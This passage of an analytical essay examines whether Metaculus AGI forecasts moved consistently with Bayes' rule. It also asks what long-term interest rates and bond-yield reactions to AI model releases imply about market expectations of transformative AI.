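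Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to over three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasts moved 20% more than they should have. People whose forecasts moved a lot on one event tended to show the same pattern on others, which suggests a stable habit. Prices for sports events on the betting exchange Betfair came close to passing the test after the researchers removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise. No one seems to have published such a test of AGI forecasts, though one may exist.

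### Why a median date won't do

The test works because probabilities are limited to a scale from 0 to 1, while dates have no such limits. Imagine a forecaster who gives AGI a 49% chance of arriving before 2035, because current methods might be enough, and a 51% chance of arriving after 2065, because otherwise it will need a new science. Her median is just after 2065. If a little evidence that current methods are enough raises the first probability to 51%, her median falls to just before 2035. A change of two percentage points has moved her median by about thirty years.

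Augenblick and Rabin similarly prove that any sequence of expected values, however volatile, could be highly likely for some rational forecaster. One could still compare the movement of an expected date with the fall in its variance, but forecasts that give only a headline date don't report the variance. Medians pose a further problem because they should often drift in a predictable direction, for example moving later as uneventful years pass.

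The headline "from 2070 to 2033" therefore doesn't show whether anyone broke Bayes' rule. The test needs the probability of arrival by one fixed date, and the published quartiles make a rough reconstruction possible. For "weakly general AI" by the end of 2025, they imply:

| Date of forecast | Chance by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| February 2021 | About 15% |
| Mid-2023 | About 50% |
| December 2024 | About 31% |
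| July 2025 | About 25% |
| January 2026 | 0% |

The first figure is a guess between the 10% chance forecasters gave AGI of arriving in the next few years and the 25% chance they gave it of arriving by 2029. The last figure is zero because the deadline had passed and the question was still open.

Total movement is about 0.22, against a starting uncertainty of 0.13, so the community's forecast moved about three quarters more than expected under Bayes' rule, which suggests overreaction. But if the series begins in mid-2023, movement is only 0.10 against a starting uncertainty of 0.25. That is less than half the expected amount, which suggests underreaction. Neither result is statistically unusual. Adding the 2026 and 2027 deadlines would help little, since the same news moved all three probabilities.

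### Should a forecaster expect to be more alarmed later?

Anyone who watched the Metaculus dates fall from 2020 to 2023 might have expected them to keep falling. Carlsmith's argument implies that a forecaster who expected this should already have moved their own forecast to an earlier date. Carlsmith makes the argument about the risk of an AI catastrophe, but it also applies to arrival dates.

In his example, someone thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, she will put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, and otherwise at 10%. Her probability today should therefore be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. But GPT-6 is still abstract to her, and when she imagines it being scary smart, the chance of catastrophe feels like only 20%. Her probability today is therefore 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 18%. When GPT-6 arrives and is scary smart, she jumps to 50%, even though she had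 thought this outcome 80% likely.

The inconsistency could cost her money. Suppose someone asks her today to agree to sell, for $30, a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe, with the sale to go ahead only if GPT-6 is scary smart. She expects the ticket to be worth $20 to her in that case, so she agrees. When the time comes, she values it at $50. (Carlsmith sets aside the difficulty of collecting on such a ticket.)

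Carlsmith admits to a similar mistake. He once estimated a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that people would build the relevant systems by then. These estimates imply that if he ever faced such systems, he would on average be about 92% confident of survival. On reflection, he expected to be much more frightened than that.

The same check works for a timeline. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2035. She also gives an 80% chance that an AI will complete month-long software projects within two years, and says that this would raise her AGI forecast to 40%. These three probabilities are inconsistent. Even if she would lower her forecast to zero should AI miss that milestone, her current forecast should be 0.8 × 40% = 32%.

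As Davidson's slowly falling forecast showed, however, someone can predict the direction of her next update without breaking Bayes' rule. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace, another AI researcher, with an example in which the estimate will probably rise. A passenger in a boat on a river thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill her, so her chance of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will tell her. She expects to see no sign, and her estimate will then rise to 10%. This is consistent with Bayes' rule because the sign, if it appears, will cut her estimate to zero. But she can't expect to end up much above 10%. If she passes the place for the sign and her estimate jumps to 50%, she never really believed her earlier figures.

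The fall in the easier question's date looks less dramatic given the limit that conservation of expected evidence puts on large updates. In February 2021 the community gave "weakly general AI" about a 25% chance of arriving by 2029, and by October 2022 it gave about a 50% chance by 2028. Rational forecasters could have considered such a doubling nearly 50% likely beforehand, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 3 would justify it. The change in the harder question's forecast may have been a bigger shock. If its forecasters gave AGI a 5% chance of arriving by 2033 when the median was 2070, that chance later grew about tenfold.

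Carlsmith's argument also depends on the later reaction being the better one. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that once she boards, she will think a crash is likely, but she shouldn't adopt that estimate while she is still on the ground. Carlsmith generally trusts his future self more, because he will have seen more of the evidence by then, but he calls this a judgement call. Small pieces of news warrant some caution. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. A forecaster who expects the next chatbot demonstration to excite her more than it should can plan to discount her reaction, and she has no reason to become more excited in advance.

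Carlsmith's charge applies only to people who expected the change beforehand, and an earlier forecast date doesn't show that they did. Metaculus could ask forecasters how they expect forecasts to change. In 2021 it had a question on whether the community's odds of human-level AI by 2040 would triple within a month, which would raise a 60% forecast to 81.8%. Conservation of expected evidence implies that a forecaster at 60% should give such a rise at most a 73% chance of ever happening, and usually a much lower chance of happening in any particular month. If forecasters had regularly answered such questions, their expected and actual updates would now be easy to compare.

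### What could explain the large shifts

The simplest explanation is that AI improved faster than people had reason to expect. Surveys of AI researchers support this. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 a year later, and that the date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Different people answered these surveys, and the questions were not about Atari games or model cars, so the shift was not specific to Metaculus. The researchers and the Metaculus users had seen the same new models. Their agreement makes it likely that those models were better than expected, but it does not show that either group updated by the right amount.

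Todd's own errors reflect both surprise and slow reaction. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, and his forecasts often fell about halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was a reasonable response to two plausible trends, but it made his forecasts too low when the faster one continued. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. But he also says he had failed to appreciate that on the usual growth curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, a mistake he could have corrected without any new evidence.

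Forecasters who react too slowly should tend to keep revising in the same direction, because each revision includes part of the last update that they failed to make. The Metaculus medians did keep falling between 2020 and 2023, but this is weak evidence of slow reaction, since there are only a handful of readings and a run of real surprises would produce the same pattern. The movement test is not much help here. A forecaster who moves from 10% to 50% in ten-point steps has a movement of 0.04 while her uncertainty grows by 0.16, so she shows an excess of 0.20, as though she had overreacted. Augenblick and Rabin say that other tests are better at detecting a drift towards one answer. Separating slow reaction from luck would require many questions, including some where the news was disappointing.

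The forecasters have also changed. According to Metaculus, the easier question had 1,554 forecasters in December 2024 and about 1,800 in July 2026, and the platform gives recent forecasts more weight. New people can move a community forecast even when nobody changes their mind. Suppose sceptics give AGI a 10% chance by 2035 and enthusiasts give it 60%. If enthusiasts grow from 30% to 70% of the active forecasters, the average rises from 25% to 45%. A famous release could plausibly attract people of either kind. Augenblick and Rabin followed individuals, so turnover doesn't explain the excess movement they found, though it could explain any excess in a Metaculus median. A fair test would follow the same users over several years.

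Reinterpretation of the criteria seems to be the best explanation for the slide since 2024. AI has beaten nearly everyone's forecasts in that time, yet the median date for the easier question is still about two years away, which makes sense if the remaining obstacles have little to do with general progress. On Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, which opened when the Metaculus date was October 2025, one trader bet against it because of the Atari game and the rule that a single system must pass every test. Companies have little financial reason to have their best models learn *Montezuma's Revenge* in under a hundred hours of play, so the date may now mostly reflect when somebody will choose to run the test.

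A forecaster who had reread the rules in this way would be right to move her date later, but her revision would provide no information about transformative AI. The harder question has a similar problem with its model-car requirement, although people may also have come to think its criteria are too easy to meet. On Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a play-money market with seven traders, the price implied a 76% chance that whatever system resolves the question will not deserve to be called AGI.

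Metaculus invites users to list the factors behind a forecast, which might have shown how many were thinking about the criteria. In October 2025, the most popular factor on the easier question was a Chinese war over Taiwan, with 27 votes, followed by an AI enrolling at an art school in Vienna, with 22. Reliable AI agents, the kind of progress the question is meant to track, received one vote.

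## What long-term interest rates say about transformative AI

A government bond's payout doesn't depend on anyone deciding whether AGI has arrived. Its price may still contain information about AI, because the amount people will pay today for a dollar in 2055 depends on how rich they expect to be by then and whether they expect to be alive. In early 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this to argue that investors did not expect transformative AI soon. They expanded the argument later that year in the paper *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*.

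Someone who expects to be much richer in a few years has little reason to save now, and someone who expects to be dead has even less. If many people save less, there is less money to lend, and borrowers have to offer higher interest. Expectations of either rapid growth or extinction should therefore raise real interest rates. Share prices are harder to interpret, because the prospect of growth might raise them while the prospect of extinction would lower them.

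### The formula

In its simplest form, the argument uses a standard equation called the Ramsey rule:

*r* = ρ + σ*g*

Here *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is the growth rate of consumption over the same period. The rate at which people discount the future, ρ, reflects both impatience and the chance of dying, and σ measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption to lean years followed by rich ones.

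Suppose a household consumes $100 this year and expects to consume $130 next year. If σ is 1, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to consumption, so a dollar next year is worth 100/130, or about 77 cents today. Impatience of 1% a year lowers that to 76 cents. The household will lend a dollar only if it gets back at least 1/0.76, or about $1.31, so the interest rate has to be 31%. With growth of 2%, the rate would be 3%. Most published estimates put σ between 0.5 and 5, and even 0.5 gives a rate of 16% when growth is 30%. In the data that Chow and colleagues used, real rates never went above 5%.

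Now suppose that consumption won't change but there is a 50% chance of human extinction within the year. Someone who borrows $10 at no interest has a 50% chance of repaying it, so her expected repayment is $5. She will want to keep borrowing until the interest rate reaches 100%, when she would owe $20 and her expected repayment would be $10.

Nobody knows the arrival date, so Chow and colleagues also built a version with uncertainty. It uses Ajeya Cotra's 2022 timeline, which they smooth to a 2% chance of transformative AI each year until 2030, 3% through 2036 and 4% through 2052. If transformative AI arrives, there is a 15% chance that it kills everyone and an 85% chance that the economy grows by 30% a year from then on. Without it, growth stays at 1.8%. The 30-year real rate comes out at 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if transformative AI is impossible. Other timelines give other increases, shown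 here beside the average yearly chance of arrival that each one implies over the 30 years:

| Chance of transformative AI | Average yearly chance | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.6% | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.2% | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra) | 3.3% | 3.1 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.7% | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 12.9% | 13.0 points |

The last two columns nearly match because a bondholder treats transformative AI much like the risk of default, and asks for extra interest roughly equal to the yearly chance that it arrives. If it arrives ten years before her bond matures, she will either be dead or consume about 14 times as much as before, so the payout will be worth very little to her. The danger of the AI has little effect on the predicted rate in this model, which rises only from 5.8% to 6.3% when the chance that the AI kills everyone goes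 from 0 to 100%.

### Evidence that growth expectations move rates

Chow and colleagues measured real interest rates using inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices. For a larger sample, they subtracted professional forecasters' predictions of inflation from ordinary bond yields. The forecasts cover 89 countries over about 30 years. Most researchers instead subtract an estimate of expected inflation based on past inflation, which Chow and colleagues think is too crude. They then compared ten-year real rates with the growth that forecasters expected over the same ten years.

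When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by between 0.2 and 1 point, with an average of 0.53. Under the theory's assumptions, this slope estimates σ. If the average slope held at much higher growth rates, a jump in expected growth from 2% to 30% would raise real rates by about 15 points.

That is a very long extrapolation. To limit noise, the main analysis left out cases where forecasters changed their expected growth by more than half a point between surveys, although including them mostly gave similar results. Changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the variation in rate changes. The paper's test of causation, which uses patent announcements as shocks to growth expectations, was unfinished in 2023. The abstract of the December 2024 version, reposted by Climateer Investing (2025), says that higher growth expectations cause higher long-term rates.

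There is less evidence on extinction, since nobody has measured how its probability has changed over time. Chow and colleagues rely instead on studies of individuals. When a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the first step of the argument, that people who expect to die sooner invest less, but they don't show that a shared danger raises interest rates. Surveys from the Cold War don't resolve this, because accounts of them conflict. The 2023 post reports that people who feared nuclear war saved less, while the paper reports that in most of the studies they saved more.

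### What low rates implied in 2023, and in 2026

In 2021, Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%. At the end of 2022, the US 30-year real interest rate was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" timelines of less than ten years and did not seem to consider transformative AI very likely even within 30 to 50 years.

Rates have risen since. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded on 31 March 2026, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years, but did not change his conclusion. He considers that rate normal by historical standards and attributes most of the increase since the pandemic to central banks' efforts to control inflation. He still thinks full automation of labour could eventually speed up growth dramatically,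 but he infers from the bond market that investors do not expect it in the next five, ten or perhaps even twenty years.

Halperin also acknowledges that expectations of 5% growth would be hard to detect in interest rates, though expectations of 30%, or even 10%, would raise rates unmistakably. The median LEAP expert expected only 5% growth in 2050, even with rapid AI progress. Low rates are therefore evidence against explosive economic growth within a decade or two, but they are much weaker evidence about the AI progress most economists have in mind, and weaker still about when AGI will first exist.

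### Long timelines or mispriced bonds

Chow and colleagues say low rates mean either that transformative AI is probably far away or that investors are wrong and bonds are badly mispriced. They prefer the first reading as a starting assumption, because anyone who could spot a large mispricing could make money by correcting it. They also give examples of prices reflecting facts that were not yet public. After the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded, investors apparently identified the responsible company before investigators had released anything definite. In the 1950s, shares in lithium producers soared around the announcement of the first hydrogen bomb tests, when lithium's role in the bomb was still secret.

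In both cases some people already knew the answer, but nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, and investors have never priced anything like it. Chow and colleagues say that how well markets forecast over long periods still needs to be tested.

If the second reading is right, someone with short timelines could bet against long-term government bonds, which lose value when rates rise. The percentage loss is roughly the rise in rates multiplied by the bond's duration, the average wait for its payments. By this rule, a fund with a duration of 20 years would lose about 60% if rates rose by three percentage points. The actual loss would be somewhat smaller because the rule overstates large falls. Chow and colleagues estimate that such a rise would cut the value of long-term US government debt by about $1 trillion.

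This bet would have paid off so far. The 30-year real rate rose by 1.15 percentage points between the end of 2022 and March 2026, enough to lower the price of a bond with a duration of 20 years by about a fifth. That figure doesn't include the cost of holding the position. The profit doesn't show that investors had begun to expect transformative AI, because the bet pays if rates rise for any reason. It also loses if rates fall, even if the person who made it is right about AI.

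An investor who bets on extinction through interest rates needs other investors to change their minds while she still has time to spend the winnings, as with a contract on extinction. Professional traders have even less reason to make the bet, because a fund manager would probably lose his job if he were wrong and wouldn't live to benefit if he were right. The usual pressure to correct a wrong price may therefore be weak for extinction risk.

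The other option is to borrow at today's rates and spend the money now. Chow and colleagues suggest that philanthropists with short timelines might do this to pay for AI safety research. This strategy doesn't depend on other investors coming to share the borrower's view, but it requires a loan lasting decades at close to the government's rate, which few people can get.

### Models in which the answer changes

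The Ramsey rule assumes that growth makes an extra dollar less valuable. Chow and colleagues acknowledge two cases where this assumption might fail. If people care only about how much they consume compared with others, growth that enriches everyone equally gives them no reason to save less. New products can also keep money valuable. A rich person in 1900 could not buy antibiotics at any price, and if AI leads to drugs that add decades of healthy life, people may want to save for them. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) similarly objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". In both of Chow and colleagues' cases, the prospect of growth would leave interest rates unchanged, though the prospect of extinction would still raise them.

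Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has published one model in which transformative AI raises rates for a different reason and another in which it lowers them. In the first, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), AI takes over human work, and the income from that work goes to whoever controls the AI systems. Each household's share of the AI labour depends on its wealth when the technology is invented, so households compete to build up wealth beforehand. In the model, one-year interest rates rise to 10–16% before any breakthrough.

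In Maresca's model, interest rates rise even though households race to save, which would normally lower rates. The interest rate exceeds the rent that capital earns in production because owning capital also secures a claim on future AI labour. Suppose a machine earns 4% of its price each year, and the claim on AI labour is worth another 8%. Someone who lends out her money instead of buying the machine gives up both, so she will want about 12% interest. Maresca notes in a forum post on the model, *Strategic wealth accumulation under transformative AI*, that households consume less in the short term because they save more. In Chow and colleagues' model, households save less. Both models predict higher interest rates, but they make opposite predictions about saving, which economists can also measure.

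*AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) presents Maresca's second paper, in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free rate falls to near zero. The equity premium, the extra return investors demand for holding shares, rises from 6% to over 20%. Yields fall slightly at every maturity, even if firms adopt AI very quickly. Households in this model differ, so average growth no longer describes what each household can expect.

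That can reverse the result. For example, a household that consumes $100 this year might face two equally likely outcomes next year: AI raises the value of its shares and its consumption rises to $300, or AI takes its members' jobs and its consumption falls to $50. Its expected consumption is $175. If it were certain of that amount, it would lend only at about 77% interest, by the same calculation as before. But a safe dollar next year is worth 33 cents today in the good case and $2 in the bad one, or about $1.16 on average after discounting for impatience. The household would therefore pay $1.16 today for that dollar, which is an interest rate of about −13%. It would also demand a high return on shares, because they pay most in the good case, when extra money is worth less to it.

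Chow and colleagues had expected inequality to matter less. They argued that rich investors' expectations largely determine asset prices, and that 30% growth would have to benefit nearly everyone. Their later paper weakens the first argument, because in one model it reviews, the interest rate depends on whoever most wants to save. If AI threatens most people's wages, that could be a worried worker with some savings rather than a future billionaire. The second argument is stronger, but people who expect to benefit eventually may still fear a few years without work.

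Whether the prospect of transformative AI raises or lowers long-term interest rates therefore depends mainly on whether people expect to be richer in nearly every future or fear being poor in some, and on whether owning capital before the breakthrough brings a reward that lending doesn't. Nobody has observed an economy approaching full automation, so choosing between these assumptions is largely a matter of judgement.

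A forecaster can allow for this with Bayes' rule. Suppose she gives a 20% chance that investors expect transformative AI within ten years. If they don't expect it, she thinks a 30-year real rate below 3% is 90% likely. If they do, she thinks such a rate is 5% likely under Chow and colleagues' model but still 90% likely under Maresca's second model. If she trusts only Chow and colleagues' model, seeing a rate of 2.75% should lower her 20% to about 1%. If she gives the two models equal weight, it should lower it only to about 12%. Both results are probabilities about what investors expect, so she still has to decide how much investors know about AI.

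### The natural rate of interest

Long-term yields also include compensation for risk, such as the chance that rates will rise after someone buys the bond. To remove these effects, economists estimate the natural rate, often written r*, which is the short-term real rate they would expect once temporary shocks have passed. "Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?" (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) uses four models of bond prices to estimate the average short-term real rate that investors expect five to ten years ahead. The four estimates rose by 0.96 to 1.47 percentage points from their lows in 2020 and 2021 to September 2025.

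The estimates rose roughly as they should have if investors had gradually come to expect an AI boom in the early 2030s. But Christensen and Rudebusch found that the estimates fell, on balance, in the days around major AI releases. They attribute about a fifth of the increase to news about government budgets and call the rest a puzzle. They also recognise that investors may learn about AI gradually, from company earnings and from watching others adopt it, and that a study of particular dates would miss this.

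Policymakers also disagree about whether AI will raise or lower interest rates. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, expects AI to raise the natural rate, because firms will want to invest more and households that expect higher wages will save less. The Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, thinks AI will hold down prices by expanding what the economy can produce, which would let the Fed keep rates lower for some time.

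Rachel (2025) argues that an account of the natural rate should also explain wealth, saving and investment. For instance, the long fall in the rate before the pandemic came with a doubling of wealth relative to national income, so a theory that explains only the fall is incomplete. The same approach would help with AI, because a rise in rates caused by people saving less, as Chow and colleagues predict, should look different in the national accounts from a rise caused by companies borrowing to build data centres.

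### What AI investment implies about growth

Halperin says company borrowing is probably raising rates already, and mentions a bond issue of about $27 billion by Meta. Such heavy spending on AI is compatible with bond investors' expectation of ordinary growth. Suppose companies spend $500 billion on data centres that wear out in five years, and investors want a return of 8%. The data centres have to earn about $140 billion a year after running costs: $100 billion to replace worn-out equipment and $40 billion for the return. That is less than 0.5% of output in a $30 trillion economy, and some of it could be money that customers would otherwise have spent on something else.

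Spending on this scale therefore implies that companies expect a large new industry, but not that they expect the whole economy to grow at 30% or even 5%. Halperin thinks a boom like that of the late 1990s, with very fast revenue growth at AI companies, is entirely plausible without transformative AI. Investment would be harder to justify this way if it kept growing much faster than the economy for many years, because the earnings needed to pay for it would become a large share of output.

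### Debt, demographics and the missing baseline

To infer a probability from the level of interest rates, one has to know what the level would be without AI. In Chow and colleagues' model, the extra interest is roughly the yearly chance of arrival, so each assumed baseline implies a different answer. For the 2.75% rate of March 2026, the approximate results are:

| Assumed 30-year real rate without AI | Extra interest due to AI | Implied chance within 30 years |
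|---|---|---|
| 2.8% (the model's own baseline) | None | 0% |
| 1.6% (actual rate, end of 2022) | 1.15 points | 29% |
| −0.4% (actual rate, start of 2022) | 3.15 points | 61% |

None of these baselines is obviously right. The 30-year real rate rose by two percentage points in 2022, and Chow and colleagues attributed the rise to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. In their model, a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 raises the rate by only about half that much.

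The effects of slower changes are just as hard to separate from those of AI. More government debt tends to raise rates because investors have to buy the extra bonds. Christensen and Rudebusch found that ordinary ten-year yields rose by a total of about 0.65 percentage points around budget news between 2020 and 2025. After the inflation of the early 2020s, investors may also want more compensation for the risk that it will return, and less trade and investment between rival countries could reduce the supply of foreign savings. Ageing populations tend to lower rates because people save more for longer retirements. Any of these changes could obscure a modest effect from AI, and a rise caused by debt could be mistaken for one.

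Chow and colleagues reply that growth of 30% would outweigh every other influence on interest rates. This is convincing for short timelines. A 50% chance of transformative AI by 2032 would have added 6.5 percentage points, so it would fit a rate of 2.75% only if the rate without AI were about −4%, far below anything recorded for American 30-year bonds. The reply is not convincing for a 20% chance by 2043. If their model is right, interest rates can rule out a widespread expectation of explosive growth within ten years, but for the 2040s the conclusion depends on what the rate would be without AI.

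A bond with payments tied to economic growth would help with the baseline. France once issued such bonds, and *The Risk-free Rate and the Risk-adjusted Growth Rate* (Panageas, 2026) used them to measure directly how much growth investors expected after allowing for risk. If a government sold growth-linked and inflation-linked bonds with the same maturity, debt and demographics would affect both prices, and the difference between the prices would depend much more on expected growth. That difference would reveal little about the risk of extinction, since neither bond would pay if it happened.

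## How bond yields move when new AI models are released

In May 2026 the yield on 30-year US government bonds reached its highest level since 2007. According to Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026), analysts blamed heavy borrowing by technology companies, fear of inflation and changing expectations about the Federal Reserve. Nobody can say exactly how much each contributed.

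An event study avoids this problem by measuring how prices change around the dates when news arrives. Suppose a bond yields 4.5% when a company releases an AI model that is much better than investors expected, and three weeks later it yields 4.4%. The government's debt and the age of the population hardly change in three weeks, so the yield probably moved because of something investors learned in that time. That might have been a jobs report rather than the model. But over thirty releases, unrelated news should push yields up about as often as down, so most of its effect should cancel out. The average change is then an estimate of the effect of the releases, and it doesn't require knowing what yields would have been without AI.

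An event study measures only how yields respond to surprises. If investors had guessed exactly how good a new model would be, its release would not move yields, however important they thought AI was. Unrelated news also cancels out only if it doesn't tend to coincide with model releases.

### Thirty release dates

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied how US Treasury yields moved around major AI model releases. Their July 2026 version covers 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major new model, between November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and December 2025. They chose these four because the laboratories' models most consistently ranked near the top of the Arena leaderboard. For each date, they tracked yields on ordinary Treasury bonds and on TIPS, the Treasury's inflation-linked bonds, from 15 trading days before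 the release to 15 after, and from 30 before to 30 after.

Yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. A fall of 0.1 percentage points raises the price of a bond with a ten-year duration by about 1%. Most of the decline began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Information may have leaked by then, since laboratories often let outsiders test a model early. METR, for example, had a version of GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

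The windows overlap heavily. Thirty windows of 61 trading days add up to 1,830 days, in a period with only about 800, and sixteen of the releases came in 2025 alone. Andrews and Farboodi therefore used a regression, a method they took from a follow-up study by the economist Daniel Björkegren:

change in yield on day *t* = Σ α*ⱼ* + noise

The sum has one term for every release whose window includes day *t*, and *j* is the number of trading days since that release. If two laboratories release models ten trading days apart, the day midway between them is day +5 for the first and day −5 for the second. The regression treats that day's change as the typical effect of a day +5 plus the typical effect of a day −5. Adding up α over the whole window gives the total effect of a release. This works properly only if all releases have similar effects and those effects add together. Andrews and Farboodi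 call it imperfect but better than ignoring the overlap.

### Sorting releases into faster and slower

Some releases disappoint, and averaging good and bad news together could hide the effects of both. To separate them, Andrews and Farboodi used the harder of the two Metaculus questions, on the "first general AI system". They compared the median predicted date 15 trading days before each release with the median 15 trading days after. The median moved earlier around 17 releases, which they call "faster", and later around 13, which they call "slower".

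Metaculus users may revise their forecasts more slowly than bond traders revise prices. A longer window would capture more late revisions, but also more reactions to unrelated news.

Whichever window is used, a 2025 release that gave forecasters no new information would usually be labeled "slower", because this median has tended to move later since the end of 2024. Seven of the 13 "slower" releases date from 2025, and some of them may have been uninformative rather than disappointing.

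### How unusual the falls were

Yields move all the time, so thirty dates picked at random would also show some average change. The permutation test picks thirty random dates 5,000 times, matching the number of real releases in each year, and reruns the regression on each set. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the real one if the releases had no effect. The test assumes that release dates are effectively random within a year, which would be wrong if laboratories rushed out a model whenever a competitor released one.

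The time-shift test avoids this assumption. It keeps the release dates fixed and shifts the whole yield series forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. It assumes instead that yields behave the same way throughout the period. Because it also needs a long stretch of data after the last release, it can use only 22 of the 30 dates, which makes it less likely to detect a real effect.

Andrews and Farboodi examined twelve bond series (seven maturities of ordinary Treasuries and five of TIPS), which gives luck twelve chances to produce a striking result. They corrected for this by comparing the most extreme of the twelve changes with the most extreme one in each random draw. The corrected p-values are:

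| Releases | Permutation, 15 days | Permutation, 30 days | Time shift, 15 days | Time shift, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 "faster" | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 "slower" | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

For all 30 releases, only the first figure passes the usual 5% threshold. Testing two window lengths also raises the chance of a false positive. Andrews and Farboodi suggest doubling the smaller p-value to get one result per test, which gives 0.078 for the permutation test and 0.16 for the time shift. For the "faster" releases, the results are 0.014 and 0.06. The evidence that yields fall is therefore suggestive for model releases in general and fairly strong for "faster" releases.

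A significant result for one group and an insignificant one for the other don't prove that the groups differ, especially when the second group has only 13 members. A third test addresses this by ranking all 30 releases by how far the Metaculus date moved and by how far yields moved, then comparing the two rankings. For ten-year TIPS the correlation was 0.61, so yields tended to fall most when the AGI date moved earlier. The corrected p-value was 0.003 with the 15-day window but 0.441 with the 30-day one. A result that depends this much on the window needs confirmation from new releases, even though longer windows contain more noise.

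This pattern is a puzzle for the simple theory of Chow and colleagues, which predicts that yields should have risen around the "faster" releases.

### Checking for other causes

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed and investors rushed into government bonds. To see whether such coincidences explain the result, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis, leaving out each possible set of one, two or three release dates in turn. Dropping any single date changed little. Dropping certain pairs or trios made the result for "faster" releases statistically insignificant, but yields still fell.

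They also controlled for surprises in economic data, stock-market volatility and the tone of economic news, and the falls around "faster" releases remained significant at longer maturities. Those falls were also unusual compared with random dates drawn only from days with other scheduled events, such as Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports or Treasury auctions. When they split the sample into three periods, yields fell around "faster" releases in each one, though each period contains few events.

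The evidence from the stock market is weaker. Shares in Nvidia, whose chips several of the laboratories use, and the S&P 500 index mostly moved as they did around random dates. It is odd that AI news would move government bonds but not Nvidia's shares. However, share prices are much more volatile than bond yields, so a moderate reaction could be hard to see.

Christensen and Rudebusch object to the long windows because much unrelated economic news arrives in six or twelve weeks. They think investors with money at stake should work out what a release means within days, so they used three-day windows for 26 of the releases, up to September 2025. They also corrected the date for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google had made available on 11 December 2024, seven weeks before the date that Andrews and Farboodi use. Yields still fell in the shorter windows, and the four estimates of the natural rate of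 interest dropped by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. No one or two dates accounted for most of the decline.

This is useful support because a three-day window leaves much less room for coincidence. But Christensen and Rudebusch found that yields in the same years also fell around Federal Reserve meetings and rose on other days.

### What the falls imply in a simple model

Andrews and Farboodi first interpret the falls with a model in which one representative household stands for all investors. In such a model, yields can fall because the household expects less growth, is less certain about growth, or sees a smaller chance of an outcome that makes bonds worthless, such as extinction or an economy so abundant that nobody needs money.

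The interest rates implied by TIPS for periods more than ten years ahead help measure the role of uncertainty. In the paper's economic model, uncertainty about long-run growth compounds, so more of it should lower the most distant rates most. A change in expected growth, or in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, should lower all the distant rates by about the same amount. The rates fell nearly evenly, by an average of 0.098 percentage points per AI model release, which suggests that uncertainty played little part.

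Under the Ramsey rule, if σ (the strength of the preference for steady consumption) is 2, a fall of 0.098 points in the interest rate means that investors expect annual consumption growth to be 0.098/2 = 0.049 points lower. If expected growth did not change, the annual probability of an extreme outcome must have fallen by 0.098 points. Both could also have fallen by smaller amounts.

Changes in the perceived chance of extinction or abundance can't fully explain how yields moved, because they would affect the prices of ordinary Treasuries and inflation-linked ones (TIPS) by the same proportion. For example, if the chance that money will be worthless in 2045 fell from 10% to 5%, both kinds of bond maturing that year would become about 5.6% more valuable, and the ratio of their prices would stay the same. But around the releases, ordinary Treasuries gained value relative to TIPS at long maturities.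 Investors may have come to expect lower inflation in the long run.

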